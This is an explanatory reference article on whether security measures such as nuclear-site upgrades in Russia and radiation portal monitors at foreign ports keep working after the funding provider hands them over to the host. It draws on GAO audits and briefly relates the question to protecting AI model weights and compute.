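# Whether security measures survive handover to partners and outside hosts

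## What handing over a security measure involves

Governments and companies often pay for security measures at places they do not run. For example, a government may buy fences and cameras for a foreign nuclear site, or a software company may put its product on another firm's computers and set conditions on who may access it. At some point the people who run the place take over the work and the bills, and the protection then depends on them.

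In 2003 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that ran most American nuclear security assistance abroad, began equipping foreign seaports with radiation portal monitors. These are pairs of tall sensor panels that sound an alarm when a container passing between them gives off radiation. NNSA paid for the installation and local officials ran the monitors. According to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, NNSA also covered maintenance and technical support for about three years. It then transferred the equipment and all related duties, including the financial ones, to the partner country. However, officials in two of the five countries the auditors visited were unsure they could find the money, and NNSA had not finished its plan for following up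 after the transfer.

The *provider* is the government or company that installs, pays for or requires the security measure, in this case NNSA. The *host* is the state, company or institution whose premises hold the protected item. At *handover*, the host takes over running, maintaining and paying for the measure. The *transition period* is the agreed time before handover when the provider still pays for upkeep and training. *Sustainability* is the host's ability to keep the measure working without the provider's money, staff or supervision.

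In practice, a provider can stay involved after the handover date. NNSA drew up transition plans with its partners that included steps such as scheduled maintenance and refresher courses, and it kept a help desk open to them after the transfer. Sri Lanka and Colombia asked for more than three years. A host can therefore own a measure outright and still rely on the provider for advice, so sustainability is a matter of degree.

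The AI cases concern two things worth protecting, model weights and compute. The model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers. To train it, a program compares the model's output with examples, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished numbers, called weights, fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying for the training. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Chips are physical goods, so inspectors can count them and governments can attach conditions to their export, although customers on another continent can also rent their use over a network. Weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it may with stolen uranium.

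The provider in these cases may be a government that sets security conditions for exported chips, or an AI company that runs its model on somebody else's machines and relies on confidential computing. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator. The host is the company that runs the data centre. A complete handover of the kind NNSA planned may never happen, because software can let a provider keep some control remotely.

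### The seven elements

In its work in Russia, NNSA used seven "sustainability elements" to judge whether a nuclear site could look after its own security. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) reprints a version that the Department of Energy supplied in May 2004, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) summarises the one in NNSA's 2013 guidelines. Both versions cover the same subjects in different wording. The table combines them and marks the points that come from the 2004 version.

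| Element | What it means in practice | Evidence that a site has it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Named people plan, run and test security, and have the authority to do so | Documented roles; the site's own plans; independence from production managers (2004) |
| Written procedures | Staff have instructions for every key task | Procedures that match national regulations; a process for evaluating them; emergency instructions (2004) |
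| Training | Staff know how to do the work and newcomers can learn it | Training on site, with resources and a schedule; retraining after mistakes (2004) |
| Cost analysis | The site knows what the system costs over its whole life | Estimates for running and replacing equipment; possible sources of money other than the United States (2004) |
| Maintenance | Technicians service, repair and calibrate equipment on time | A master list of equipment and its needs; spare parts; warranties or service contracts |
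| Performance testing | Regular trials show whether the measure still detects, delays or stops what it was built for | An internal review programme; faults found and corrected; a count of incidents |
| Control of changes | Nobody alters the system before qualified staff have checked the effect on security | Reviewed changes that staff know about and understand; a control board (2004) |

The elements depend on one another. If a camera on a perimeter fence breaks, the site needs a spare, money budgeted for it in advance, and a technician trained to fit it. Without money for parts, the camera stays broken even if the site is strong on the other six elements. If the only camera on sale is a different model, somebody has to check that it covers the same stretch of fence. Somebody should then test the new camera by walking along the fence to see whether the guards notice.

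US project teams rated each site on each element as low, medium, high or unknown. They looked mostly for evidence of preparation, such as a plan, a list or a budget line. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a site can have all the right documents and still have detectors that don't work. Performance testing comes closest to measuring protection directly.

Records of a security measure can be a poor guide to the protection it provides, even when the United States runs the measure at home. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs portal monitors at its own ports of entry and tracks the share of time they are available. *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), reports that this figure does not establish that a monitor can detect a radioactive threat. The monitors do not alert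 staff when they fail, so staff have to test them.

The 2004 list was also a weak guide to what happens after handover, because some of its evidence came from visits by US teams and would stop when the visits did. On these visits, the teams observed whether staff followed the procedures and whether equipment looked well maintained.

### Five ways a measure can stop protecting

The elements describe what keeps a measure going. Measures also lapse in different ways, which need different remedies. The five categories of lapse below are this reference's own; neither NNSA nor GAO uses them. One site can have several of these problems at once.

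*Ageing* includes ordinary wear and the arrival of threats that the designers did not plan for. By the time the United States and Russia stopped cooperating in 2014, some of the cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years had become obsolete, and one expert whom GAO interviewed worried about drones and cyberattacks. Equipment can also last longer than planned. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expected its portal monitors to last 13 years, but studies summarised in GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) suggested that the fleet of almost 1,400 could run until at least 2030 if it had proactive maintenance and a continuing supply of spare parts. CBP met those conditions only in part. DHS OIG found that it had checked 1,095 sensor panels for a known form of degradation in 2018 and had not repeated the check since, though it kept recalibrating the monitors.

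*Disuse* means that the equipment works but people have stopped using it or responding to it. It can happen without any handover. At American seaports, DHS OIG (2013) found portal monitors that staff used rarely or never. All cargo there was still screened, so the idle monitors wasted scarce equipment more than they weakened security. A port with only one monitor would have no other to screen its cargo if staff stopped using it.

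*Loss of access* differs from the other four kinds of lapse because it does not necessarily weaken the measure. The provider can no longer send parts or train people, and it cannot see for itself whether any of the other lapses has occurred. At one Russian site, several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished when cooperation ended, and the American team could not find out whether the site ever completed them.

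*Repeal* removes the rule that obliged the host to keep the measure, so the host is free to switch it off even if the equipment works perfectly. Experts told GAO that they expected Russian sites to neglect the insider threat, which is theft or sabotage by people with authorised access, unless the Russian government required protection against it. They were discussing a missing rule, but the same reasoning applies to a repealed one. A measure that exists only as a licence condition is even more exposed, because it disappears with the condition.

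*Faulty set-up* covers measures that never protected as intended, such as an alarm threshold set too high or an access list that admits everyone. The fault can lie in the instructions even when the equipment works. CBP's directive required officers to carry out operational checks on portal monitors, but DHS OIG found that some local procedures omitted the checks and some gave no guidance on what to do when a monitor was down. In response, CBP ordered the field offices to rewrite the procedures.

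### What slow repair does to a chain of equipment

The effect of poor maintenance is easy to underestimate, and a made-up example gives a sense of its size. Imagine a part that fails on average once every 104 weeks, or two years. The share of time for which it works, its availability, follows from a standard formula that Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, a NASA reference sheet, gives as

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair).

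A part that runs for 104 weeks between failures is available 104/105 of the time, or 99%, if each repair takes 1 week. If each repair takes 26 weeks, it is available 104/130 of the time, or 80%. The part is equally reliable in both cases, since it breaks just as often per week of operation.

Most security measures have several parts. A radiation detector is useful only if a data link carries its signal and somebody at an alarm desk receives it. If all three parts have the same failure and repair times and fail independently, the chain's availability is that of one part cubed. If quick repairs keep each part working 99% of the time, the chain works about 97% of the time and is out of action for roughly 10 days a year. If slow repairs reduce each part's availability to 80%, the chain works about 51% of the time and is out of action for nearly six months a year.

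The decline is also quick. The same NASA sheet gives a formula for availability at a given moment. If all three parts are working on the day of handover and repairs take 26 weeks from then on, the chance that the whole chain is working falls to about 63% after half a year and 54% after a year.

The formula assumes that the three parts fail and recover independently. If they always broke down and came back together, the slow chain would be up 80% of the time. The formula also treats each part as either working or not working, so a detector that has power but has lost its sensitivity counts as working.

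Hardly any repair takes 26 weeks of a technician's time. Most of such a delay would be spent waiting for a purchase order, customs clearance, or a part that the manufacturer no longer stocks. In *Availability*, Adams (2016) distinguishes inherent availability, which assumes ideal support and excludes logistical and administrative delays, from operational availability, which includes them. If the slow site needs one week of repair work and loses the other 25 to waiting, its inherent availability is the same 99% as the quick site's. A provider that judges equipment by its design figures would see no difference between the two sites.

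Even a well-funded agency can miss its target in its own country. CBP wanted its large vehicle scanners, which are mostly X-ray machines, to be available 95% of the time in fiscal year 2024. They averaged 90%, and only just over half of the machines reached the target, according to Benedict's GAO testimony to Congress, *Border Security* (2026). CBP has since written penalty clauses into its maintenance contracts. These scanners are a different technology from portal monitors, and their record doesn't show how equipment at a foreign port would perform, but it does suggest that the 99% in the example is a demanding standard.

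### Failing open and failing closed

How much a breakdown matters depends on what happens while the security measure is down. Electric door locks are a simple example. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, explains the choice between two types for research buildings. When the power goes off, a fail-secure lock stays locked from the secure side, while a fail-safe lock lets people through. The designer has to weigh security against the need to get people out of a fire.

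When a security measure loses power or upkeep, it *fails open* if the protected activity carries on without it and *fails closed* if the activity stops too. A portal monitor normally fails open, because lorries can still drive between its panels when the power is off. In the slow-repair example, a port could go on shipping containers through the six months of the year when nobody was screening them. The terminal would lose no business, so it would have little commercial reason to hurry the repair.

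An AI chip that needed a fresh authorisation code from its exporter every month, and stopped calculating without one, would fail closed, so the host would have a strong reason to keep the measure working. But an expired contract or a fault at the exporter's end would also halt legitimate work, which would give the host a reason to look for a way round the mechanism.

Failing closed protects only against faults that the mechanism can detect. For example, a port could wire its barrier to stay down whenever the radiation portal monitor lost power. But if the monitor's panels still had power and had lost sensitivity, the barrier would keep rising for every lorry, and only a test with a radioactive source would reveal the fault.

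## Nuclear sites in Russia since 1993

The United States planned to hand over security at Russia's nuclear sites gradually, but Russia ended the cooperation before the handover was complete. The work began because Russia inherited about 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the two main bomb materials, when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The material was in forms that one or two people could carry. GAO noted in 2001 that 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for a weapon.

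Soviet security had relied on close surveillance of nuclear workers and severe punishment. That system weakened in the 1990s, while sites paid wages late and criminal groups grew stronger. Employees therefore had more reason to steal and a better chance of getting away with it. Russian sites also lacked modern equipment to detect theft quickly. The US Department of Energy began working with them in 1993 and set up the Material Protection, Control and Accounting programme in 1995. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) took over the programme in 2000.

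### What the United States installed

The programme had three parts. Physical protection meant fences, metal doors and surveillance cameras. Material control meant badge systems that limited who could enter a storage area, and seals that showed whether anyone had opened a container. Accounting meant instruments for measuring nuclear material and databases for recording where it was. Fences do little to stop an employee who wants to steal uranium, because he has permission to enter the site. Seals and inventories are more likely to expose him.

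The teams worked in two stages, which GAO described in 2007. "Rapid upgrades" took 6 to 12 months and were simple to maintain. They included bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and locks, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. "Comprehensive upgrades" usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, closed-circuit television, central alarm stations and computerised accounts. Most of the protection against insiders came in this second stage, which also relied more on electronics and therefore needed more upkeep.

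Some of the equipment was sturdy enough to work for years without a technician. At Mayak, a major producer of plutonium for Russian weapons, the programme laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container carried a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal. The blocks could only delay a thief, however. Detecting one still depended on sensors, cameras and alarms, which needed regular maintenance.

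In February 2001 the Department of Energy counted 252 buildings at 40 Russian sites that needed better security. It had finished or partly finished work in 115 of them, which held about a third of the 603 tonnes, and GAO put the cost so far at about $601 million. GAO reported that by 2010 the programme had upgraded 195 of the 214 buildings then in its plans. NNSA was then still supporting 25 sites, and their later progress is the best documented. Seven belonged to the nuclear weapons complex and stood in closed cities. Many of the other 18 held material for research reactors or other civilian purposes.

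GAO says the work on Russian nuclear material cost more than $1 billion in total. This figure is probably conservative, because in 2007 GAO had already counted about $685 million for upgrades at Russian material sites and $494 million for related work, nearly all of it in Russia, and spending continued for another eight years. The related work included secure lorries and railway wagons, training centres and help with drafting regulations. A separate effort protected Russian nuclear warheads.

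### A handover date that moved

At first the Department of Energy expected to support each site for up to three years after installation. By 2001 it thought some sites would need longer, because they were poor, needed technical help or gave security a low priority. It estimated that the whole programme would last until 2020 and cost $2.2 billion, including $712 million to help Russia support and operate the systems.

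Congress wanted Russia to take over sooner, and in 2002 it told the Department of Energy to work towards a security system that Russia alone would support by 1 January 2013. The two governments later agreed plans under which American funding would fall gradually as Russian funding rose. But in 2010 GAO found that work on sustainability had not started, or had barely started, at some of the sites. NNSA roughly estimated that it would need another $150 million a year after 2012, mostly for upgrades and upkeep at individual sites. GAO suggested an extension, and Congress moved the deadline to 1 January 2018.

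The agreement that had given the work its legal framework since 1992 expired in June 2013, and cooperation continued under a different treaty. In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation. A few existing contracts ran to completion, but Russian sites otherwise became responsible for their own upkeep three years earlier than planned.

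The US Congress also restricted the programme, largely barring NNSA from paying for new work in Russia starting with fiscal year 2015. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so when GAO reported in 2020, and Congress had tightened the conditions for a waiver. Russia's agreement alone would therefore not have been enough to restart the programme.

### How project teams scored the sites

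Project teams of specialists from American national laboratories rated each of the 25 sites on the seven sustainability elements, so a full round produced 175 ratings.

For its 2020 report, GAO compared the ratings it had reported in 2010 with the latest ones, most of which dated from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half, but many sites still had low ratings. NNSA had reworded some of the elements when it revised its guidelines in 2013, but its officials considered the old and new versions similar enough to compare.

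These proportions show the direction of change but not how ready the sites were. GAO's public version of a classified report omitted the underlying counts. In an invented example, if the 175 ratings in 2010 had included 40 highs and 80 lows, the change would have produced 60 highs and 40 lows, and most ratings would still have been below high. In another, if they had included 80 highs and 20 lows, the same proportional change would have produced 120 highs and 10 lows, and the sites would have looked nearly ready. The second example fits the published findings less well, because 10 low ratings could affect at most 10 of the 25 sites, and GAO wrote that "many" sites had low scores.

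The site's security organisation earned high ratings more often than any other element, and it also improved the most. Russian sites had evidently become better at planning and coordinating their own security. This matters because a site that cannot plan will not order spare parts in time. But the rating could rest largely on documents, so it is weak evidence that an alarm would sound. The raters' teams had also designed and carried out the upgrades, which gave them a stake in the results. This may have made them generous, although they still recorded many low scores.

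### Work left unfinished

After Russia ended the cooperation, each team wrote a final report on its site. GAO sorted the concerns in all 25 reports into categories and found that six of them accounted for about 70% of the total:

- how quickly guards could respond
- performance testing
- money for upkeep
- physical protection systems
- security culture, meaning how seriously staff took security
- access and cooperation at the sites

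Two projects that stopped at one site show what the first and fourth of these could mean. One would have moved the guards' building, at a cost of $1 million, so that they could reach an intruder sooner. Fences and doors only delay a thief, so the guards have to arrive before he leaves. The other would have spent $300,000 on new software for the central alarm station and other security systems. NNSA had agreed the contracts and set aside the money for both, but Russia ended cooperation before signing.

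Elsewhere, teams had not replaced ageing equipment, finished perimeter fences or fitted radiation monitors at vehicle entrances. Team members estimated that they had completed 90% of the projects at one site and less at others. NNSA could not supply full records for all 25 sites, so GAO was unable to calculate how much of the planned work was done.

The national projects were in better shape. NNSA reported that it had finished or mostly finished at least 10 of its 11 efforts to build up the institutions that individual sites would rely on, such as inspectorates and training programmes. The main gap team members described was in regulation. They had planned to draft many rules with Rosatom, the state corporation that manages much of the Russian nuclear industry, but had to abandon them.

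### How the United States lost sight of the sites

Limited access hindered the work long before 2014. In 2001 the Department of Energy was not installing security systems in 104 buildings, which held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material, because Russia had not let its teams inside. Russian officials feared that access would expose state secrets. Access improved later in the decade, partly because the two sides agreed on substitutes for direct access, such as remote video. However, Russia kept some major weapons facilities out of the programme throughout.

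GAO warned in 2001 that the department had no long-term way to check whether the new systems still worked. It recommended that the department develop one with the Russian government. The department responded with a series of joint American and Russian visits and began looking into unattended monitoring equipment. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, which was fair by the standards of the time, but the joint visits could continue only as long as Russia allowed them.

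The department also bought cameras that would let Russian officials check whether guards were at their posts and staff were following procedures. It bought the equipment in 2002, assuming Rosatom would accept it, but Rosatom refused. When GAO reported in 2007, 367 of the cameras and other equipment were still in storage, which had cost about $270,000. Only five sites with weapons-usable material had the camera system by the end of fiscal year 2006, none of them under Rosatom. Even at those five, the cameras were mainly a tool for Russian supervisors and could not have replaced American visits.

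Few Americans visited the sites after 2014. NNSA officials told GAO that the final site reports were the most recent direct assessments, but that they were based mainly on observations from 2014 or earlier and were probably no longer accurate. In a May 2019 report to Congress, NNSA said that because of the funding ban it lacked the insight it needed to monitor past improvements. GAO asked to interview Russian officials and site representatives, but the Russian government declined. GAO also requested threat information from the Central Intelligence Agency and did not receive it.

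In 2020, the auditors publicly reported that little information was available about security at any of the 25 sites, including the condition of equipment the United States had paid for. The US government may know more than it has published, since the Department of Energy gave the auditors classified briefings. This evidence predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it cannot show how the war affected the sites' budgets or staff.

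### What happened when access lapsed before

Two earlier interruptions suggest what may happen to equipment when the provider leaves. The Department of Energy completed its upgrades at one Russian facility in 1998, and Russia then barred the department's officials from 1999 through 2002. When they returned in September 2002, they found the equipment in a "severe state of disrepair". The department had to spend about $800,000 on repairs, which it did not expect to finish until fiscal year 2007. GAO cited the case in 2007 as a warning about what could happen once American help ended.

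Something similar happened in Belarus, where the programme had equipped a nuclear research centre at Sosny. It finished the first phase in December 1997, but American sanctions then kept it away. A team that visited in June 2003 noted several deficiencies that needed immediate attention. The State Department allocated $1.85 million for design work and further upgrades, but Belarus suspended the project for a time because of concerns about sharing information with a foreign body.

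Both cases suggest that serious problems can develop in four or five years without outside help. But they are weak guides to Russia after 2014. The Russian facility had to manage during the financial troubles of the late 1990s, and the department admitted that it had made no specific plans for sustaining the equipment there. By 2014 the sites had had years of training, and their ratings had improved. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because an auditor looking for risks will cite a site that fell into disrepair but might never mention one that coped on its own.

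Equipment could also fail to protect nuclear material while the United States was still paying for it. GAO's staff visited nine sites for the 2001 report and saw problems at three. One left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended during the day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did not react when the visitors set off the metal detectors on their way in. A third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but it left some of them empty and kept nuclear material in its old, weaker ones. These are mostly cases of disuse, as defined earlier. More maintenance funding would not have solved the problem of the open gate, for example. Security culture and performance testing, which bear most directly on this kind of failure, were still among the common concerns in the final site reports more than a decade later.

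GAO also warned in 2007 about how the department measured its success. The department listed 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as "secured", but 51 of them had received only the rapid upgrades and were still waiting for the second stage, which included most of the protection against insiders. The count was therefore least reliable for the insider threat, which NNSA considered the greatest. The department agreed that the measure was confusing and promised to change it. In 2010 GAO still found limited progress on upgrades against insiders and outsiders at some sites. When GAO asked about these upgrades for its later review, NNSA did not know what had happened to them.

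### Outsiders and insiders

Experts outside government told GAO in interviews that, since 2014, Russian sites had probably maintained their protection against outsiders, such as armed intruders, but were probably not protecting adequately against theft by their own staff.

The experts noted that during the cooperation, Russian site managers were more willing to devote money, training and staff to keeping outsiders out than to controlling employees. The programme had made managers take the threat from insiders more seriously, but the experts doubted that this would last without American influence and training, because Russia had no rule requiring protection against insiders when cooperation ended.

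Concern about slowing down operations may explain the managers' preference. GAO heard in 2010 that when Russian facilities expected an upgrade to slow their operations, the two sides could need several rounds of discussion and demonstration to agree on it. A fence does not interfere with production once it is up, but insider controls tend to take up time every working day, because somebody has to fetch a second person before opening a vault or stop to check a seal.

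Still, the evidence is thin. GAO interviewed only six such experts. It chose them based on recommendations, publications and professional standing, and had no recent site observations to test their views against. The experts were predicting behaviour from past habits and known incentives. Their prediction is plausible and agrees with what American teams saw before 2014, but it is not a finding about any particular site.

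One of the six experts, however, said that Russia's security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which hold the vast majority of the country's nuclear material, and that this may have reduced the insider threat in the short term. The same expert feared that sites would come to rely on guards and neglect to modernise their material accounts. That would be a return to something like the Soviet method, which worked until the state that enforced it collapsed.

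### Russia's account of its money and rules

Russian officials have long said that they can manage nuclear security without foreign help. In September 2006 the deputy head of Rosatom said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and that paying for its own projects was easier and more convenient. At the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, the Russian government said that its nuclear materials and facilities were "safely protected". Officials also told GAO that year that Russia wanted to be an equal partner rather than a recipient of aid. However, they kept security budgets secret, so outsiders could not check whether spending matched these statements.

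People at the sites were less confident. In 2001, officials at six of the nine sites GAO visited expected to have difficulty operating the systems without assistance. In 2007, officials at three of the four research institutes GAO visited worried about paying for upkeep after American support ended, and some of these institutes received no regular state funds for it. Russian law also required security equipment to be certified, and the government might refuse to maintain uncertified equipment. At eight sites, American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material still lacked the certificate in 2007.

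By 2020, the officials, laboratory staff and experts whom GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Russian sites had enough money for security. Some believed, from their own experience and conversations with Russians, that sites generally did. Others doubted that Russia had replaced the money the United States used to provide. GAO's published summary calls it unlikely that Russian funding made up for the loss, which is a firmer conclusion than the interviews behind it. Most of those interviewed agreed that funding varied from site to site. One expert said that sites with their own income, for instance from selling medical isotopes, were better able to pay for security. A few worried that managers would cut security early in a downturn because it brought in no revenue. When security equipment such as cameras breaks, a site can keep operating and selling isotopes without it.

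The evidence about the rules is better. NNSA's work with Rostekhnadzor, the regulator of Russia's civilian nuclear facilities, survived the break because the two sides shared the costs and NNSA classed it as an exchange rather than assistance. The project provided technical support for 11 regulations, including some that improved how site weaknesses and risks to material in transit were assessed. Those interviewed agreed that Russian regulation had improved, including after 2014, but they knew little about whether sites complied and thought the fines were negligible. Regulations can outlast the programme that helped to write them, but without inspection results they are only indirect evidence of protection.

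### Whether the programme succeeded

The argument that the United States left the job unfinished is based on the goal Congress set in 2002, a security system that Russia would support by itself. After two decades and more than $1 billion, many sites still had low ratings, and the final reports still listed funding and performance testing among the most common concerns. No public evidence since then shows that the sites reached the goal on their own. The programme's checks also depended on Russia's goodwill, and the department had few other ways to check once that goodwill ended.

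The case for the programme's success rests on its original aim, which was to make theft harder at a time when Russia could not do so alone. A panel of laboratory experts reviewed 30 of the 40 sites for the Department of Energy in 1999 and 2000 and concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. At six others the systems had so far achieved little or nothing, in two cases because the equipment was at the edge of the site instead of close to the material. The panel worked mostly from documents and conversations with the project teams, and generally did not visit the sites. GAO's staff visited nine sites and also believed that the systems were reducing the risk, despite the open gate and the idle guards.

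The people GAO interviewed for its 2020 report thought the upgrades had significantly improved security. They said the early work had mainly addressed the most serious gaps, so the projects still unfinished in 2014 were not necessarily the most urgent. If they are right, counting unfinished projects exaggerates the danger that remained.

Known thefts do not show whether security measures at Russian nuclear sites have lasted. US intelligence analysts wrote in their *Annual Report to Congress* in the early 2000s that Russian nuclear security was slowly improving, but they were still concerned about how much material could have gone missing over the previous ten years. In January 2007 the international press reported that Georgia had seized about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium from a Russian citizen. Such a seizure shows that material has leaked from somewhere, but the leak may have happened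 years before security improved. An absence of seizures would be just as hard to interpret, because thefts can go unnoticed.

The programme very probably reduced the risk of theft while it operated, including during the years when Russia was least able to pay for security itself. The public evidence does not show whether the protection lasted.

One part of the American effort did not depend on maintaining equipment such as cameras, because it left some buildings with no bomb material to steal. A related NNSA programme helped Russia to move highly enriched uranium into fewer buildings and to dilute some of it into a form that cannot be used in weapons. By 2010 the programme had cleared 25 buildings and one whole site, well short of its goal of 50 buildings and five sites. It had also helped to convert more than 12 tonnes of the uranium.

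## Radiation detectors at ports and borders

Guards and fences can't stop a thief who has already left a nuclear site with material, so the United States also paid for detectors that might catch him on the way to a buyer. In 1998 the Department of Energy set up the Second Line of Defense office, which first equipped Russian border crossings and later worked in other countries. NNSA took over the office in 2000 and extended the work to large container ports in 2003, under the name Megaports Initiative. Nearly every port had a planned handover date, and American auditors visited some ports before that date and others after it.

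### How a port screens a container

Screening usually starts when a lorry carries a container between the panels of a portal monitor. The panels measure gamma rays and neutrons. Lead can block the gamma rays from uranium or plutonium, but it generally does not stop the neutrons that plutonium also gives off, so measuring both makes plutonium harder to hide. If the reading is high enough, an alarm sounds.

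The alarm does not show what caused it. Fertiliser, bananas and ceramic tiles all contain enough natural radioactivity to set one off. A customs officer has to decide whether the container needs a second scan, using either a handheld device or a more elaborate portal, the spectroscopic portal monitor. The second scan identifies the radioactive material and locates it inside the container. If the officer still cannot explain the reading, customs staff may open the container or ask another agency for help.

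Some containers never pass through a gate, because cranes move them from one ship to another. NNSA developed mobile detectors for these "transshipped" containers, including one mounted on a straddle carrier, a tall vehicle that lifts and moves containers around a port.

NNSA first signed an arrangement with the host government, then surveyed the port, trained local staff, and installed and tested the equipment. During the transition period of about three years, it sent officials to check that the monitors were properly calibrated and in use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also analysed data from most ports every month to see whether the monitors were working. Local staff ran the monitors from the first day, so handover mainly changed who paid for upkeep.

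Staffing was an obstacle from the start. GAO's *Preventing Nuclear Smuggling* (2005) found that NNSA had finished work at only two ports, Rotterdam in the Netherlands and Piraeus in Greece. NNSA could offer free equipment but did not offer to pay the staff who would respond to alarms. Some governments did not want to hire the extra customs officers, and some feared that screening would delay cargo.

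### Early problems at land borders

By the end of fiscal year 2005, three American departments had spent about $178 million on detectors and training for 36 countries, most of it at land borders. When GAO reviewed this work in 2006, officials from all three departments said they worried about corruption. Border guards were often badly paid and worked in remote places, so a smuggler might bribe one to switch off a monitor or ignore an alarm. The Departments of Energy and Defense were installing links that sent alarm data to regional and national command centres, so a guard who switched off a monitor would have to explain it to his superiors. In some places the United States also planned to equip both sides of a border, so that a smuggler would have to bribe the guards of two countries.

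Maintenance was a more ordinary problem, and the auditors had better evidence of it. In 2002 the Department of Energy became responsible for portal monitors that other American agencies had left in 23 countries. Its own review in November 2005 found that equipment failures at many of these sites went unattended, often for months. Many of the monitors were also an older type that could not detect neutrons. When a monitor was beyond repair, the department replaced it with one of the same type, usually for less than $5,000. A full modern system could cost up to $1 million per site. The department wanted a new agreement with each government before spending that much, and had upgraded one site by 2006.

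Nobody had taken responsibility for maintaining about 1,000 handheld detectors that the State Department had given away. At a border post in Georgia, GAO staff watched guards search vehicles with a detector last calibrated in 1997, although the manufacturer said it needed calibration every year. The guards could still take readings, but they had no way of knowing whether the readings were right.

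The United States also did not know where all of its equipment was. It had given away more than 7,000 handheld devices, and 17 countries had received them from more than one American agency. No agency kept a master list, although GAO had asked for one in 2002. State Department advisers abroad were supposed to keep track of the equipment in their countries. Of the nine GAO interviewed, five did not know this was part of their job, and four said their information was out of date.

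The United States had lost access to the equipment in two countries. American restrictions on aid to Belarus prevented the Department of Energy from maintaining 38 portal monitors and almost 200 handheld devices there, and GAO described their condition as unknown. Turkey had asked the department to stop maintaining another 41 monitors and more than 150 handheld devices.

### What auditors saw at eight ports

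By August 2012 NNSA had equipped 42 of the 100 ports in its plans, and by December 2011 it had spent about $850 million. For its 2012 audit, GAO visited eight of these ports, in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain. It chose them for features such as size, cost and time in the programme, so they were not a representative sample, and the problems there may have been more or less common at the other 34.

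The portal monitors at these ports generally worked, but staff often did little with the results. Staff at seven of the eight ports made only limited use of their equipment for second scans. Customs officers in one country told the auditors that 17 containers had set off alarms the day before and that they had sent one for a second scan. At a port in another country, the monitors produced about 200 alarms a day, and staff scanned two or three containers a second time.

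The officers compared each alarm with the container's shipping documents and let the container go if the declared cargo would naturally give off radiation. NNSA taught its partners to choose containers for a second scan this way, because rescanning every container that set off an alarm could hold up the port. American ports of entry, by contrast, must rescan every such container. A senior official at an international terminal company told GAO that it was "very easy" for exporters to lie about what a container held. Smugglers could also add something after the container had left an honest exporter.

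By a rough calculation, a smuggler's container at the port with 200 daily alarms would have about a 0.9% chance of reaching a second scan. The port passed about 73% of its containers through a portal monitor. If the smuggler's container would certainly set off the alarm, and officers choose 2.5 of every 200 alarms at random for a second scan, the chance is 0.73 × 2.5/200. If every alarm led to a second scan, it would be 73%. Officers do not choose at random, so a smuggler with careless paperwork would run a much higher risk. But one who hid uranium among ceramic tiles and declared the tiles might run an even lower risk, because his documents would explain the alarm.

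Customs officials in Panama said that the country's four ports with radiation monitors scanned less than 1% of their container traffic. About 85% of the containers that pass through the Panama Canal are transshipped, which makes them difficult to scan. Operators at two of the terminals also refused to scan more because they saw no economic benefit in it. NNSA objected to GAO's criticism of Panama, saying that it had deliberately begun by placing monitors where they would scan the high-risk containers that American customs officers had selected for inspection. The low percentage was therefore partly a result of the design. Still, NNSA's stated goal was to scan as many containers as possible, and the terminal operators did not share that goal.

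The most serious case was at a Caribbean port, where American customs officers worked in the room next to the staff who ran the portal monitors. The officers told GAO that alarms periodically went off for several hours to a week before anyone responded. They eventually got annoyed enough by the noise to call the local customs office, but they never learned whether anyone had inspected the containers. The port was short of customs staff. NNSA said the country had since hired a new lead officer and more employees, whom it would train in September 2012.

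### Before and after handover

Several of the problems in these cases cannot clearly be attributed to the end of American support, because they either began before the planned handover date or cannot be dated. The table combines the two sets of findings with GAO's appendix, which gives the planned handover date for almost every port.

| What auditors reported | Handover | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|
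| Broken portal monitors left for months, 2005 (GAO) | United States still responsible for upkeep | Before |
| Handheld detector in Georgia not calibrated since 1997 (GAO) | No agency had taken on maintenance | After, in effect |
| Less than 1% of containers scanned in Panama (GAO) | December 2011 at two ports, January 2013 at two | Both |
| Two or three second scans for about 200 alarms a day (GAO) | January 2010, if the port was Antwerp | Probably after |
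| One second scan for 17 alarms (GAO) | Port not named | Unknown |
| Alarms unanswered for up to a week (GAO) | Port not named | Unknown |

GAO did not name the port that had 200 alarms a day and a scanning rate of 73%, but Antwerp is the only port in its appendix with that rate. If the port was Antwerp, customs officers were skipping second scans about two years after Belgium took over. They may also have skipped them while NNSA was still paying. The auditors did not compare any port's practice before and after the handover, so their report can't settle this.

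The Panamanian ports come closest to such a comparison. By early 2012, two of the four were past their planned handover date, but customs officials gave the same low rate for all four. The end of American support cannot explain the low rate at ports that were still receiving that support. Geography and the terminal operators' attitude, both present from the start, are better explanations.

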